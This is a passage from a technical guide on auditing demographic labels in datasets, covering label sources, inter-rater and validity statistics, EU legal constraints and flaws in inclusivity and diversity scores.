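For very large datasets, even apparent labels cost too much. LAION-400M has about 400 million images with captions from the web, and researchers have used it and similar collections to train models that connect pictures with text. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in it automatically, in four steps:

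1. A detection model drew a box around each person it found. After they removed boxes too small to judge, about 200 million remained, in 108 million images.
2. Three models that process both images and text labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed (several people of different genders) or unclear. The researchers picked 100,000 boxes as training examples, nearly all of them boxes on which the three models agreed.
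3. To find examples for seven racial or ethnic groups, they searched the captions for related countries and terms. The same three models labelled people in 7 million of the images, and again only unanimous labels counted.
4. They trained one classifier for gender and one for race or ethnicity on these examples, and ran both on all 200 million boxes.

The classifiers marked 42% of the boxes as men and 35% as women. About 28% of the people looked White, four times as many as in the next largest group, and more than half had no clear race or ethnicity. White people therefore make up more than half of those with a label, but an auditor can't assume that the rest have the same mix.

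This is probably the only practical way to label such a dataset, because at FHIBE's cost per image, 108 million images would cost around $8 billion.

A classifier predicts the label that its training examples would suggest. If people labelled those examples by eye, it predicts an apparent label. Here other models labelled them, so the result is one step further from human judgement. Using only the examples on which all the models agreed removes many mistakes, but it probably also favours people who look typical of their group. Girrbach and colleagues found that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden.

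Such labels can't represent people for whom the classifier has no category. The classifier here has only two genders and no category for Native American or mixed-race people. People missed by the detection model are harder to notice, because anyone without a box isn't counted at all.

Classifier-generated labels suit questions about rough proportions in large datasets and about how a dataset portrays people who look a certain way. For example, Girrbach and colleagues searched for captions with crime-related words and found that people who looked Middle Eastern made up about three times as large a share of the matching images as of the whole dataset. How these people identify matters less here, because a model trained on the images learns to connect crime with their appearance.

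Classifiers can also influence labels that people produce. Moussi and colleagues describe an earlier project that used human annotators to label faces and a classifier to determine which groups already had enough images. If the classifier often mistakes one group for another, the search for a group can end too early, and this won't be apparent from the labels on the chosen images, even if those labels are correct.

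Many datasets mix the sources, as a comparison of these five shows.

| Dataset | Sex or gender | Age | Ethnicity | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations | self-reported | self-reported | none | apparent, eight raters |
| FHIBE | self-reported pronouns | self-reported | self-reported ancestry | self-reported, with checks |
| FACET | apparent | apparent | none | apparent, three annotators |
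| WIDER-FAIR | apparent, one annotator | none | apparent, one annotator | none |
| LAION-400M annotations | classifier-generated | none | classifier-generated | none |

An auditor should record the source of each attribute separately, because sources can differ within a dataset. In Casual Conversations, for example, only two of the three attributes are self-reported.

### Names and addresses

Loan records and insurance claims have no photographs, but they do have names and addresses. Researchers in the United States often use these to estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts from the share of each racial group among people with a given surname, and adjusts it according to where the person lives. The estimated chance that the person belongs to group $j$ is

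$$\frac{a_j b_j}{\sum_k a_k b_k}$$

Here $a_j$ is the share of people with that surname who belong to group $j$, $b_j$ is the share of the group's members who live in the person's neighbourhood, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose 40% of the people with a given surname are Black and 60% are White, and that one in 10,000 of the country's Black people and one in 50,000 of its White people live in the neighbourhood. The two products are 0.4 × 1/10,000 = 0.00004 and 0.6 × 1/50,000 = 0.000012, so the chance that someone with that surname who lives there is Black is 0.00004 / (0.00004 + 0.000012), or about 77%.

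The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. It can misclassify people who took a surname through marriage or adoption, and it tends to miss Black people who live in mostly White areas. It also needs official statistics on ethnicity, which some countries, such as France, don't collect in their census.

The method works better for totals than for individuals. If 100 people have this surname and live in this neighbourhood, the best estimate is that 77 are Black and 23 are White. An auditor who gave each person the more likely label would count 100 Black people and no White people, and might wrongly report that White people were missing.

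### Hospital and official records

Medical image datasets usually take their demographic labels from hospital records. These labels look more authoritative than an annotator's guesses, but some of them are also guesses. An ethnicity field may hold the patient's own answer, a relative's answer, the guess of a receptionist who was uncomfortable asking, or an entry copied from an earlier visit, and it looks the same in every case. Guesses are probably more common for patients who arrive unconscious or don't speak the staff's language.

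An auditor can ask the hospital for its admission form and its instructions to staff, and check how many entries are marked "declined" or "unknown". If almost none are, staff may have filled in missing answers themselves. Unless the hospital can show that patients answered the question, it is safer to treat these ethnicity labels as apparent.

Age is usually more reliable, because the hospital calculates it from a date of birth. Sex can be ambiguous, since a record may contain a person's sex at birth, legal sex or current gender. Labels from identity documents can be ambiguous in the same way. One example is MORPH, a collection of face photographs whose gender labels, according to Hazirbas and colleagues, come from government-issued ID.

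### How labels expose people

Demographic labels make an audit possible, but they can also harm the people they describe. Hutiri and Hoag warn that in some jurisdictions a person's pronouns could lead to discrimination. If a face is published with a label for disability or pregnancy, anyone who recognises the face learns something that the person may have kept private. The risk is greatest in small groups, because one person among three is easier to identify than one among three thousand. But small groups are also the most likely to be missing from a dataset, so they have the most to gain from an audit.

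Consent helps where dataset creators can get it. FHIBE's participants can withdraw at any time. When they do, Sony issues a new version without their images and tells everyone who downloaded the old one to delete it, so an auditor should state which version a score refers to. Withdrawal can't undo models or publications that already used the data. A right to withdraw may also be of little use to people whose images came from the web. Andrews and colleagues give the example of FFHQ, a face dataset that people can opt out of but may not know they are in.

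One way to protect people is to publish totals and keep the individual labels private. FHIBE does this for disability, pregnancy, country of residence, and height and weight. Totals are enough to compute the scores for a single attribute, but outsiders can't test the labels, change the age bands or look at combinations. For example, if a dataset of 1,000 people has 500 women and 500 people over 50, the number of women over 50 could be anything from 0 to 500.

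Totals can also reveal individuals' answers. If someone withdraws and the creators update the totals, anyone who compares the two versions may be able to work out that person's answer. Publishers of statistics often hide small counts for this reason, for example by replacing any number below ten with "fewer than ten". This is a problem for an inclusivity score, because an absent group and a group of nine then look the same.

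A trusted third party could also hold the labels, run the audit and publish only the results. It can examine combinations and test the labels without showing them to anyone else. However, everyone else has to trust its competence and independence, it costs money, and the data could leak from one more place. Andrews and colleagues suggest that a board or charitable trust of participants' representatives could decide how others may use a dataset. This would give those at risk some control, but it would be hard to arrange for millions of strangers from the web.

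Creators can also restrict the labels to people who apply and accept certain terms. Girrbach and colleagues do this with their gender and race labels and with the classifiers that produced them. Approved researchers can then repeat the whole audit. But the creators may turn away critics, and they can't easily check what happens to copies.

Restricted access also protects some labels better than others. Anyone with the images can run another classifier to get similar labels for race and gender, but can't reliably recover a person's disability or pronouns that way. The case for restricting access is therefore strongest for self-reported labels, which are also the most useful for an audit.

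### What EU law allows

EU data protection law generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin and health, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so labels for them need only meet the ordinary rules. Disability and pregnancy count as health data. Skin tone is not explicitly listed, but it can reveal racial origin, so it is safer to treat it as a special category.

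The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains a further exception for detecting and correcting bias. It originally covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, roughly the companies that develop systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that exception with a new Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and organisations that use AI systems.

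The processing must be strictly necessary. The European Commission had proposed a looser test of simple necessity. The EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that the stricter test remain, according to the National Law Review, and legislators restored it, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. For the newly covered organisations, the possible bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. In every case, the organisation has to meet six conditions:

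- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- It limits reuse of the data by technical means and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality see the data.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
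- It records why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

These conditions affect the choice of how to protect people. If anonymous totals would answer the auditor's question, the exception probably doesn't permit using individual labels. Read literally, the ban on access by others also rules out giving the labels to an independent third party. It is less clear whether the ban stops a company from hiring an auditor who works under its instructions. Because the company must delete the labels, it may be unable to repeat an audit with them later, though it can keep the totals.

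Article 4a has applied since 27 July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus entered into force. The duty of high-risk providers to examine their data for bias starts later, on 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The European Union set the earlier date for Article 4a so that providers could begin this work in advance. Organisations that the exception newly covers may look for bias, but Article 4a doesn't oblige them to.

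The exception applies to those who provide or use AI systems and models, so a university that audits a public dataset purely for research probably can't rely on it and would need another legal ground, such as explicit consent.

Classifier-generated labels raise another legal question, because the AI Act bans systems that infer an individual's race from biometric data such as facial images. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so an auditor may still use a classifier to label one. But it can be hard to show that a dataset of faces from the web was lawfully acquired. Andrews and colleagues point out that a Creative Commons licence covers the copyright in a photograph and doesn't amount to consent from the person in it.

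## Testing how reliable the labels are

An auditor can learn what a label describes from its source, but has to test a sample of the records to find out how often the label is wrong. Labelling the sample a second time tests reliability, and comparing the labels with a better source tests validity. Labels can be reliable without being valid. For example, two annotators who both label every woman with short hair as a man will agree on those labels even though they are wrong.

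### Repeat labelling and Cohen's kappa

The simplest test of reliability is to have two annotators label the same photographs separately and calculate the percentage of labels on which they agree. This percentage can look impressive when one group is much larger than the rest. Suppose each annotator puts 900 of 1,000 people in group A and the other 100 in group B, and their labels match for 900 of the 1,000.

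| | Second annotator: A | Second annotator: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: A | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| First annotator: B | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If both had answered at random in those proportions, they would both have said A for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of people and B for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone therefore gives 82% agreement. *Cohen's kappa* is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

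$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the table, a kappa of 0.44 is a fairer summary than the 90% observed agreement because the second annotator put only half of the first annotator's 100 group B people in that group. Auditors are often most concerned with the smaller group.

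Kappa depends on the mix of people in the dataset as well as on the annotators. With the same 90% agreement but two groups of equal size, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Comparing kappas from datasets with different mixes, or setting one pass mark for all of them, is therefore risky, and publishing the whole table is better.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Ordinary kappa is poorly suited to ordered categories, such as age bands or skin tones, because it treats a disagreement of one step the same as a disagreement of nine. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of a disagreement into account. The intraclass correlation (ICC) also does this. It measures the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people rated rather than disagreement between the raters.

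The same labels can look reliable or unreliable depending on the statistic used to measure agreement. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had one expert label 3,564 people on the ten-tone Monk scale. Two more annotators then labelled 1,000 of those people, 100 for each tone. On average, two annotators chose the same tone for only 38.8% of people, but they were within one tone of each other for 88%, and the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.94.

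Matias and colleagues call this excellent agreement, which is reasonable if a one-tone difference doesn't matter. But the ICC is high partly because the sample covers the whole scale evenly. If the sample covered only three neighbouring tones and annotators disagreed just as much, the ICC would be about 0.55, because the people would differ less from one another. An auditor could use labels like these to check whether a dataset includes any very dark skin, but not to count tones 7 and 8 separately.

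These statistics require more than one annotator, and the dataset of Moussi and colleagues had only one. They instead checked whether a program could predict a face's label from the labels of the most similar faces, and it usually could. They rightly describe this as a sign that the labels are coherent, but an annotator who labeled every Central Asian face "Asian" would pass the same check, whatever those people call themselves.

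### Comparing labels with people's own answers

Testing whether labels are valid requires a reference that is more trustworthy than the labels. This can be a date of birth for age or an instrument reading for skin tone. For ethnicity, it is normally the person's own answer, which *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* describes as the gold standard.

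The result is best laid out as a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts every combination of reference and label. According to *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*, Klinger and others compared health records with patients' own answers in an older study. The records identified 70.9% of Black patients as Black, and 98.8% of other patients as not Black. At those rates, a hospital with 200 Black patients among 1,000 would get this matrix:

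| Patient's own answer | Record: Black | Record: not Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 142 | 58 | 200 |
| Not Black | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 152 | 848 | 1,000 |

The records are right for 932 of the 1,000 patients, but they fail to identify 58 of the 200 Black patients as Black. An auditor should therefore report two figures for each subgroup. *Sensitivity* is the share of a group's members who are labeled as members, here 142 of 200, or 71%. *Precision* is the share of people labeled as members who belong to the group, here 142 of 152, or 93%. With more than two groups, the matrix also shows which groups are confused with each other.

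*Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared the race and ethnicity in children's health records with their parents' answers in three American health systems, with 4,333 participants. The recorded race exactly matched the parent's answer in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the system, and the recorded ethnicity matched in 65% to 95%. An exact match is a strict test, since a record that lists one race would presumably fail it if the parent gave two. Even so, the range shows that an auditor can't assume one hospital's error rate holds at another.

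*Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, from 2025, describes a survey at two New York clinics. At one, 33% of respondents identified themselves differently from their records, and at the other, 22% did. The paper also describes a comparison of records for patients who happened to have been labelled twice because they had stayed at two different hospitals. The hospitals usually agreed about White and Black patients, but agreement was very low for everyone else.

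A hospital could check its labels with a simple survey before it releases a dataset. For *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025) asked patients and their caregivers in person about the patient's race and ethnicity, then compared the answers with the records. They surveyed people on wards and in emergency, urgent and primary care, so their sample wasn't limited to one kind of visit.

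### Skin tone

Skin tone is the only attribute here that an instrument can measure directly. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) used a calibrated colour meter on the faces of 345 people (181 Black, 164 White) and compared the readings with the lightness that a program computed from photographs of the same people.

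All the photographs were taken in one room with standard office lighting. When the cameras and dates varied, skin lightness in the photographs had a correlation of only 0.45 with the meter readings. The correlation rose to 0.78 for photographs taken on a single day and corrected for the camera, and to 0.92 for those taken with one camera and a grey background for calibration. In the uncontrolled set, the same person's lightness varied by almost 40 units on average from one photograph to another, compared with an average difference of 13 units between Black and White people.

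The participants also reported their own Fitzpatrick type by choosing a description of how their skin reacts to the sun. These answers explained 48% of the variation in measured skin lightness, while self-reported race explained 72%, despite having only two categories. Self-report is therefore not the best source for every attribute, and asking how someone's skin reacts to the sun is a poor way to find out its colour.

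Howard and colleagues then showed that bad labels can lead researchers to the wrong cause of a performance gap. They simulated face recognition scores that depended on skin lightness, age and gender but not on race, and used a standard statistical procedure to select the relevant factors. When lightness came from the meter readings, the procedure selected lightness in 97% of runs and race in 17%. When it came from the uncontrolled photographs, the procedure selected lightness in 29% and race in 99.6%. Race predicted people's true skin lightness better than the faulty measurements did, so the procedure wrongly selected race.

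Some researchers conclude that nobody should determine skin tone from uncontrolled photographs, but a 2023 study by Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues was more hopeful. Professional annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana labelled photographs of 19 people on the Monk scale, with five annotators per region for each photograph. Within each region, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which measures agreement between annotators, was between 0.86 and 0.94, and it was only slightly lower for badly lit photographs. For 18 of the 19 people, the median label was within one tone of the label approved by Ellis Monk, who created the scale.

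The two results are compatible because Howard and colleagues tested a program that averages pixels, whereas a person can see that a room is dark and allow for it. But Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues used Monk's judgement as their reference instead of a meter reading. They therefore showed that trained annotators see skin tone much as he does, but not that they can judge how much light skin reflects.

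Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues also found that annotators' answers differed systematically between regions, a kind of error that agreement within a region can't reveal. In a smaller test with professional photographers, those in India mostly gave one person in the set tones 3 to 5, while those in the United States gave the same person tones 5 to 7. If all of a dataset's annotators come from one country, they can agree closely and still give labels that annotators elsewhere would reject. For difficult photographs, they recommend ten annotators, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual total of three.

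### Race and ethnicity in photographs

Face datasets often use the same names for racial categories, but their annotators may apply them differently. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested this with four datasets labelled Black, White, Asian and South Asian. They trained a classifier on each dataset, assuming it would learn how that dataset's annotators applied the categories, and then had all four classifiers label the same faces.

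Each of the four classifiers, trained on a different dataset, matched 81% to 93% of the labels in its own dataset, but on average only 72% to 81% of those in the other three. Agreement among the four, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. Classifiers trained on separate thirds of one dataset mostly agreed with each other more than classifiers trained on different datasets did, even though each had fewer examples to learn from. This suggests that the datasets use different labelling rules.

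High agreement can be a bad sign. Khan and Fu also collected small sets of faces, 27 to 49 each, from eight ethnic groups. Kappa was 0.89 for Gambian faces but 0.58 for Ethiopian ones, and 0.96 for Korean faces but 0.47 for Filipino ones. They suspect that agreement about who is Black is so high because the datasets all contain a narrow range of Black faces. The datasets and classifiers are old, so the exact figures matter less today than the method, which works on any datasets that share category names.

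More recent tests compare classifiers with people. Girrbach and colleagues labelled web images automatically, then had two annotators check 648 of them. For race and ethnicity, the average kappa was 0.64 between the classifier and an annotator, and 0.65 between the two annotators. On average, the classifier therefore agreed with an annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Most of the confusion was among the labels White, Latino and Middle Eastern, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian.

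That is a fair result for perceived ethnicity, but it doesn't measure how the people in the images identify. The sample was also balanced using the classifier's own labels, which Girrbach and colleagues note raised the agreement between annotators. The classifier's 87% accuracy on its own test set is even less informative, because that set contains only images on which three other models had agreed.

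The gender classifier from Girrbach and colleagues matched 95% of the labels in one outside dataset and 90% in FACET, the dataset of Gustafson and colleagues. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that errors in FACET's labels may explain the lower figure. They could be right, but when the classifier and an annotator disagree, only the person in the photograph can confirm which label is correct.

Researchers sometimes make the test easier by leaving out hard cases. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared three classifiers on 1,832 computer-generated faces, treating the group requested from the image generator as the correct answer. Krippendorff's alpha for race was 0.94, and accuracy ranged from 88% to 96%. But the test covered only four racial groups, excluding Middle Eastern and Latino faces because earlier work had found that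 classifiers often confuse them with other groups. An auditor whose list includes those groups can't rely on these figures.

### Gender, age and vision-language models

Vision-language models, which accept both images and text, have made labelling very easy because an auditor can ask one for a person's age. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) tested four such models on 120 images per subgroup from Casual Conversations, a dataset with self-reported ages and genders and apparent skin types. An age counted as correct if it was within five years, and a skin type if it was within one step on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale.

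| Model | Gender | Age, everyone | Age, people 70 and over | Skin type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 54% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemma 3n | 99% | 51% | 32% | 44% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 95% | 33% | 13% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 96% | 39% | 8% | 51% |

Gender was easy for all four models to label, at least among people who describe themselves as male or female. Age was much harder, and the models tended to underestimate the ages of the oldest people. An audit using these labels could report that a dataset had few older people when it had plenty.

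When asked about skin type, Qwen answered "type 3" for 99.8% of the images from the second version of Casual Conversations, even though the sample had equal numbers of all six types. Because of the one-step tolerance, that answer counted as correct for types 2, 3 and 4 and wrong for the rest. Qwen's overall accuracy was therefore 50%, although its answers contained almost no information about skin type.

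A model's accuracy on one dataset also did not reliably predict its accuracy on another. Phi-4 got 95% of genders right on the first version of Casual Conversations and 49% on the second, where it labelled more than half of the men as women. All four models date from 2025 and three of them are small, so newer and larger ones may do much better. Elobaid's results are still a good reason to test a model on the kind of images it will label and to check its accuracy on each subgroup separately.

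Older, specialised classifiers also remain in use. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) checked a classifier trained on the FairFace dataset against reference collections of faces. The classifier got 97% of genders, 90% of races and 73% of age groups right. Its accuracy for age was 86% on one collection of adults and lower on two that included children. When it got someone's age group wrong, it always chose a neighbouring one. Such errors have little effect on an estimate of average age but can matter when a subgroup is small.

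### The label score

Mittal and colleagues score a dataset's labels only by their source, without measuring the error in them. Self-reported labels get 1, classifier-generated labels 0.67 and apparent labels 0.33. A dataset with labels from more than one of these sources gets the average.

Mittal and colleagues score a classifier's guess twice as high as a person's because a trained classifier's labels are consistent, while those of human annotators may not be. They acknowledge that views of reliability may differ with the task and the data. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), which compares two image generators, defends classifiers in a similar way, treating their labels as "consistent proxies" and not as the truth. This defence is reasonable for a comparison if the classifier makes the same errors on both sets of images, but it is weaker for an audit, which reports the make-up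 of a single dataset.

Consistency is a form of reliability, but it guarantees little, as Qwen's answers show. Elobaid set the models to always choose their most likely answer, so Qwen should give the same labels every time. A dataset with those labels would score 0.67. A classifier's labels are also only certain to be consistent for the same image file. It can label two photographs of one person differently, just as the program tested by Howard and colleagues computed very different lightness values for the same face.

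A classifier trained on apparent labels also learns the annotators' shared mistakes. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) found an example in a dataset of skin diseases. Among patients with the same disease, the odds that the labels mentioned redness were 0.17 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. A model trained on these labels repeated the pattern on new images. Three programs for finding wrong labels were also worse at spotting the missed redness than a simple method that used only the disease. These labels describe symptoms rather than demographic groups, but a classifier can learn errors in demographic labels the same way. If annotators tend to label Ethiopian people as something other than Black, a classifier trained on their labels will probably do so too.

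Under this rule, dataset creators can raise their score without learning anything new. Suppose annotators have labelled 100,000 faces by appearance, which gives a label score of 0.33. If the creators train a classifier on those labels, run it on the same faces and publish its output instead, the label score rises to 0.67, although all the demographic information still comes from the annotators.

The classifier in this example could be more accurate than the labels it learned from, because training on many labels can average out annotators' random slips, such as clicking the wrong button. But averaging doesn't remove errors the annotators share, and an auditor has to measure both kinds to know which matters more. In the test by Girrbach and colleagues, the classifier agreed with annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, which doesn't suggest that its labels should get twice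 the score.

Mittal and colleagues also write that machine-generated labels "have been shown to be more reliable than human-annotated labels" for deep learning, and cite three works, none of which is about demographic labels. Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013) describes how to train a neural network on mostly unlabeled examples by treating the network's own best guesses as correct. A 2017 paper by Tran and others estimates a face's three-dimensional shape from a photograph, and a 2019 paper by Chang and others covers face alignment, shape and expression.

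At most, such work shows that machine-generated labels can be useful for training, not that they accurately describe the people in a dataset. A model can learn well from labels with many errors if the errors are random, and a guessed label may be better than none. An audit reports the labels themselves, so they need to be compared with self-reports or another reference for the same attributes and kind of images.

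The score also ignores differences within each type of source. Labels from 25 trained annotators in five countries get 0.33, the same as labels from one person working alone. A self-reported Fitzpatrick type gets 1, although Howard and colleagues found it a poor guide to skin tone. Averaging can also hide differences between sources. Casual Conversations, which mixes self-reported and apparent labels, would get the average of 1 and 0.33, or 0.665, almost the same score as a dataset labeled entirely by a classifier.

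### The rule for medical datasets

A separate rule gives medical datasets a label score of 1 if a medical professional provides or validates "the annotations", and 0 otherwise. The rule doesn't specify which annotations. Elsewhere in the method, the word refers to labels for sex, age, ethnicity and skin tone, but in a chest X-ray dataset, the annotations that need a medical professional are the diagnoses.

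If the rule is about diagnoses, it measures something useful but unrelated to the demographic labels. A radiologist who confirms a case of pneumonia hasn't checked whether the patient's recorded ethnicity is right. If it is about demographic labels, it relies on the wrong expert, because doctors have no special knowledge of how patients identify. A hospital that carefully asked every patient would get 0 unless a medical professional also validated the answers, while the same answers in a face dataset would get 1.

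The published results don't show which meaning Mittal and colleagues intended, because their tables give only each dataset's total. For the eight X-ray datasets, which have labels for sex and age, the total is the sum of the sex, age and label scores. The RSNA Pneumonia Challenge dataset, in which radiologists marked the signs of pneumonia, has a total of 1.15. A label score of 1 would leave 0.15 for sex and age together, and a dataset that was 96% male would get more than that for sex alone. Its label score was therefore almost certainly 0, which doesn't fit a rule about diagnoses. BIMCV+, however, has a total of 1.66. With a label score of 0, it would need an almost perfect balance of both the sexes and all ten age bands, from infants to people over 70. A collection of Covid-19 X-rays is unlikely to be that balanced, so its label score may well have been 1.

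### What a score based on measured error would need

A better label score would start from a confusion matrix for each attribute, made with a sample from the dataset. The reference labels should suit the attribute, and the sample should include enough people from every subgroup. If the true sensitivity for a group is about 80%, a sample of 100 members estimates it with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and a sample of 400 reduces it to about 4.

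A simple random sample will include too few people from small groups, so the auditor will probably want to check a fixed number of records for each label. The results then need weighting. In the hospital example, suppose the auditor checks 100 patients recorded as Black and 100 recorded as not Black. About 93 of the first hundred and 7 of the second will turn out to be Black. The records list 152 people as Black and 848 as not Black, so each patient checked in the second group represents more people than each one in the first. Weighting for this gives the correct sensitivity, which is that the records identify 71% of Black patients. Without weighting, the estimate would be 93%.

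One way to turn the matrix into a number is to average the sensitivities of the $k$ subgroups and correct for guessing:

$$L = \frac{\bar{r} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average sensitivity. $L$ is 1 if every label is right, and 0 if the labels contain no information. For the hospital records, with the two groups "Black" and "not Black", $\bar{r}$ is 0.85 and $L$ is 0.70. A model that answers "type 3" for everyone has a sensitivity of 1 for type 3 and 0 for the other five types, so $\bar{r}$ is 1/6 and $L$ is 0. The rule of Mittal and colleagues would give the same labels 0.67.

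This average can be high even when the labels fail for one group. If the labels identify 95% of the members of eight ethnic groups but only 10% of the ninth, $L$ is 0.84. The auditor should therefore publish the lowest sensitivity alongside $L$, as well as the share of people who have no label. Reporting reliability separately is also useful, ideally measured from different photographs of the same people, because it shows whether more annotators would help. Adding annotators can reduce random disagreement, but not an error they all share.

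Many datasets from the web have no reference to compare the labels with, except perhaps the public birth dates of celebrities. An auditor can still measure agreement between annotators from several regions and report it as reliability. The auditor should then mark accuracy as "not measured", since readers could mistake a number based on the source alone for a measurement.

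## Computing the inclusivity and diversity scores

After testing the labels, the auditor can count the records in each subgroup and compute the scores. The formulas have some odd properties that are easiest to see when every label is correct, so we assume for now that they all are.

### The formulas

For one attribute, such as sex, let $S$ be the subgroup list and $s$ the listed subgroups that have at least one record in the dataset. The bars in $|S|$ and $|s|$ mean the number of subgroups in each. Mittal and colleagues define the inclusivity score as

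$$r = \frac{|s|}{|S|}$$

and the diversity score as

$$v = -\frac{1}{\ln|s|}\sum_{j} p_j \ln p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of records in subgroup $j$, $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over the subgroups present. The negated sum is the Shannon entropy of the shares. For $|s|$ subgroups, entropy reaches its maximum, $\ln|s|$, when they are all the same size. Dividing by this maximum makes $v$ equal to 1 for a perfectly even dataset and close to 0 when one subgroup has nearly all the records.

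Mittal and colleagues compute the attribute's score as $r \times v$ so that it reflects both which groups are present and how the records are spread over them. But readers can't tell from the product which of the two is low. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the listed groups are missing and the rest are equal in size, or that every group is present and the sizes are very unequal. Auditors should publish $r$ and $v$ as well as the product.

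The diversity score also falls slowly at first as a dataset moves away from balance. With two groups, it takes these values:

| Larger group's share | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

A dataset with three men for every two women scores 0.97, which most readers would probably take to mean that the sexes are almost equal in number. Printing the shares next to the score helps prevent this misreading.

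### When one more person lowers the score

For example, a dataset might contain 500 men and 500 women, with male, female and other as the listed categories. Two of the three categories are present, so $r$ is 2/3, or 0.667. Each share is 0.5, so the entropy is −2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5 = ln 2, or 0.693. This is the maximum for two groups, so $v$ is 1 and the attribute's score is 0.667.

Adding one person in the third category raises inclusivity to 1. The shares become 500/1,001, 500/1,001 and 1/1,001, and the entropy rises only slightly, to 0.700. The maximum entropy rises more, to ln 3, or 1.099, so $v$ falls to 0.637. The product also falls to 0.637, even though the only change to the dataset was the addition of someone from a missing group.

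The score is 0.664 with seven people in the third category and 0.668 with eight, so it takes eight to exceed the old value. A dataset creator who had found fewer than eight could raise the score by removing them from the dataset.

Writing $H$ for the entropy and rearranging the product shows when this can happen:

$$r \times v = \frac{H}{|S|} \times \frac{|s|}{\ln|s|}$$

Adding one person from an absent group always raises $H$ slightly, and $|S|$ is fixed. The last fraction is 2.89 for two groups, 2.73 for three, 2.89 for four and 3.11 for five, and it keeps growing after that. It drops only from two groups to three, so the score can fall only when a third group joins two others. Most datasets are in this situation on the three-category list for sex.

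With more groups, the formula has the opposite fault and rewards a token presence. Suppose a dataset has 250 people from each of four ethnic groups on the nine-group list. Its score is 4/9 × 1, or 0.444. Add one person from each of the five missing groups, and $r$ rises to 1 while $v$ falls only to 0.646. These five people, out of 1,005, raise the score by 45% to 0.646, although a model is unlikely to learn much about their ethnic groups from one photograph of each.

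Both problems come from treating a group with one record as fully present. In their paper on *DSAP*, a method for comparing the demographics of datasets, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023) give another reason to distrust simple presence: a rare group may appear in a large dataset and be absent from a smaller one purely by chance. For example, if a group makes up 0.1% of the people in a source of photographs, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none of them, but a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly include some. If the smaller sample misses the group, the larger one gets a higher inclusivity score only because its creators collected more photographs.

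The simplest fix is to set a minimum number of records per group, such as 30, and leave any smaller group out of both formulas. The dataset with one person in the third category would then keep its score of 0.667, and the dataset with five token members would stay at 0.444. The auditor should still list the small groups in the report.

### Single groups and small datasets

If only one subgroup is present, its share is 1 and the entropy is 0. The maximum entropy, ln 1, is also 0, so $v$ is 0/0, which is undefined. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found this case in several facial expression datasets, including JAFFE for gender and age, and three others for race.

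Setting $v$ to 0 in this case is sensible because datasets made up almost entirely of one subgroup also score close to 0. For example, a dataset of 999 men and one woman has a diversity score of 0.011. But the attribute's score is then 0, and an attribute with no labels also adds nothing to Mittal and colleagues' total. A reader therefore can't tell an all-male dataset from one whose creators never recorded sex, unless the auditor writes "one subgroup only" or "no labels" beside the number.

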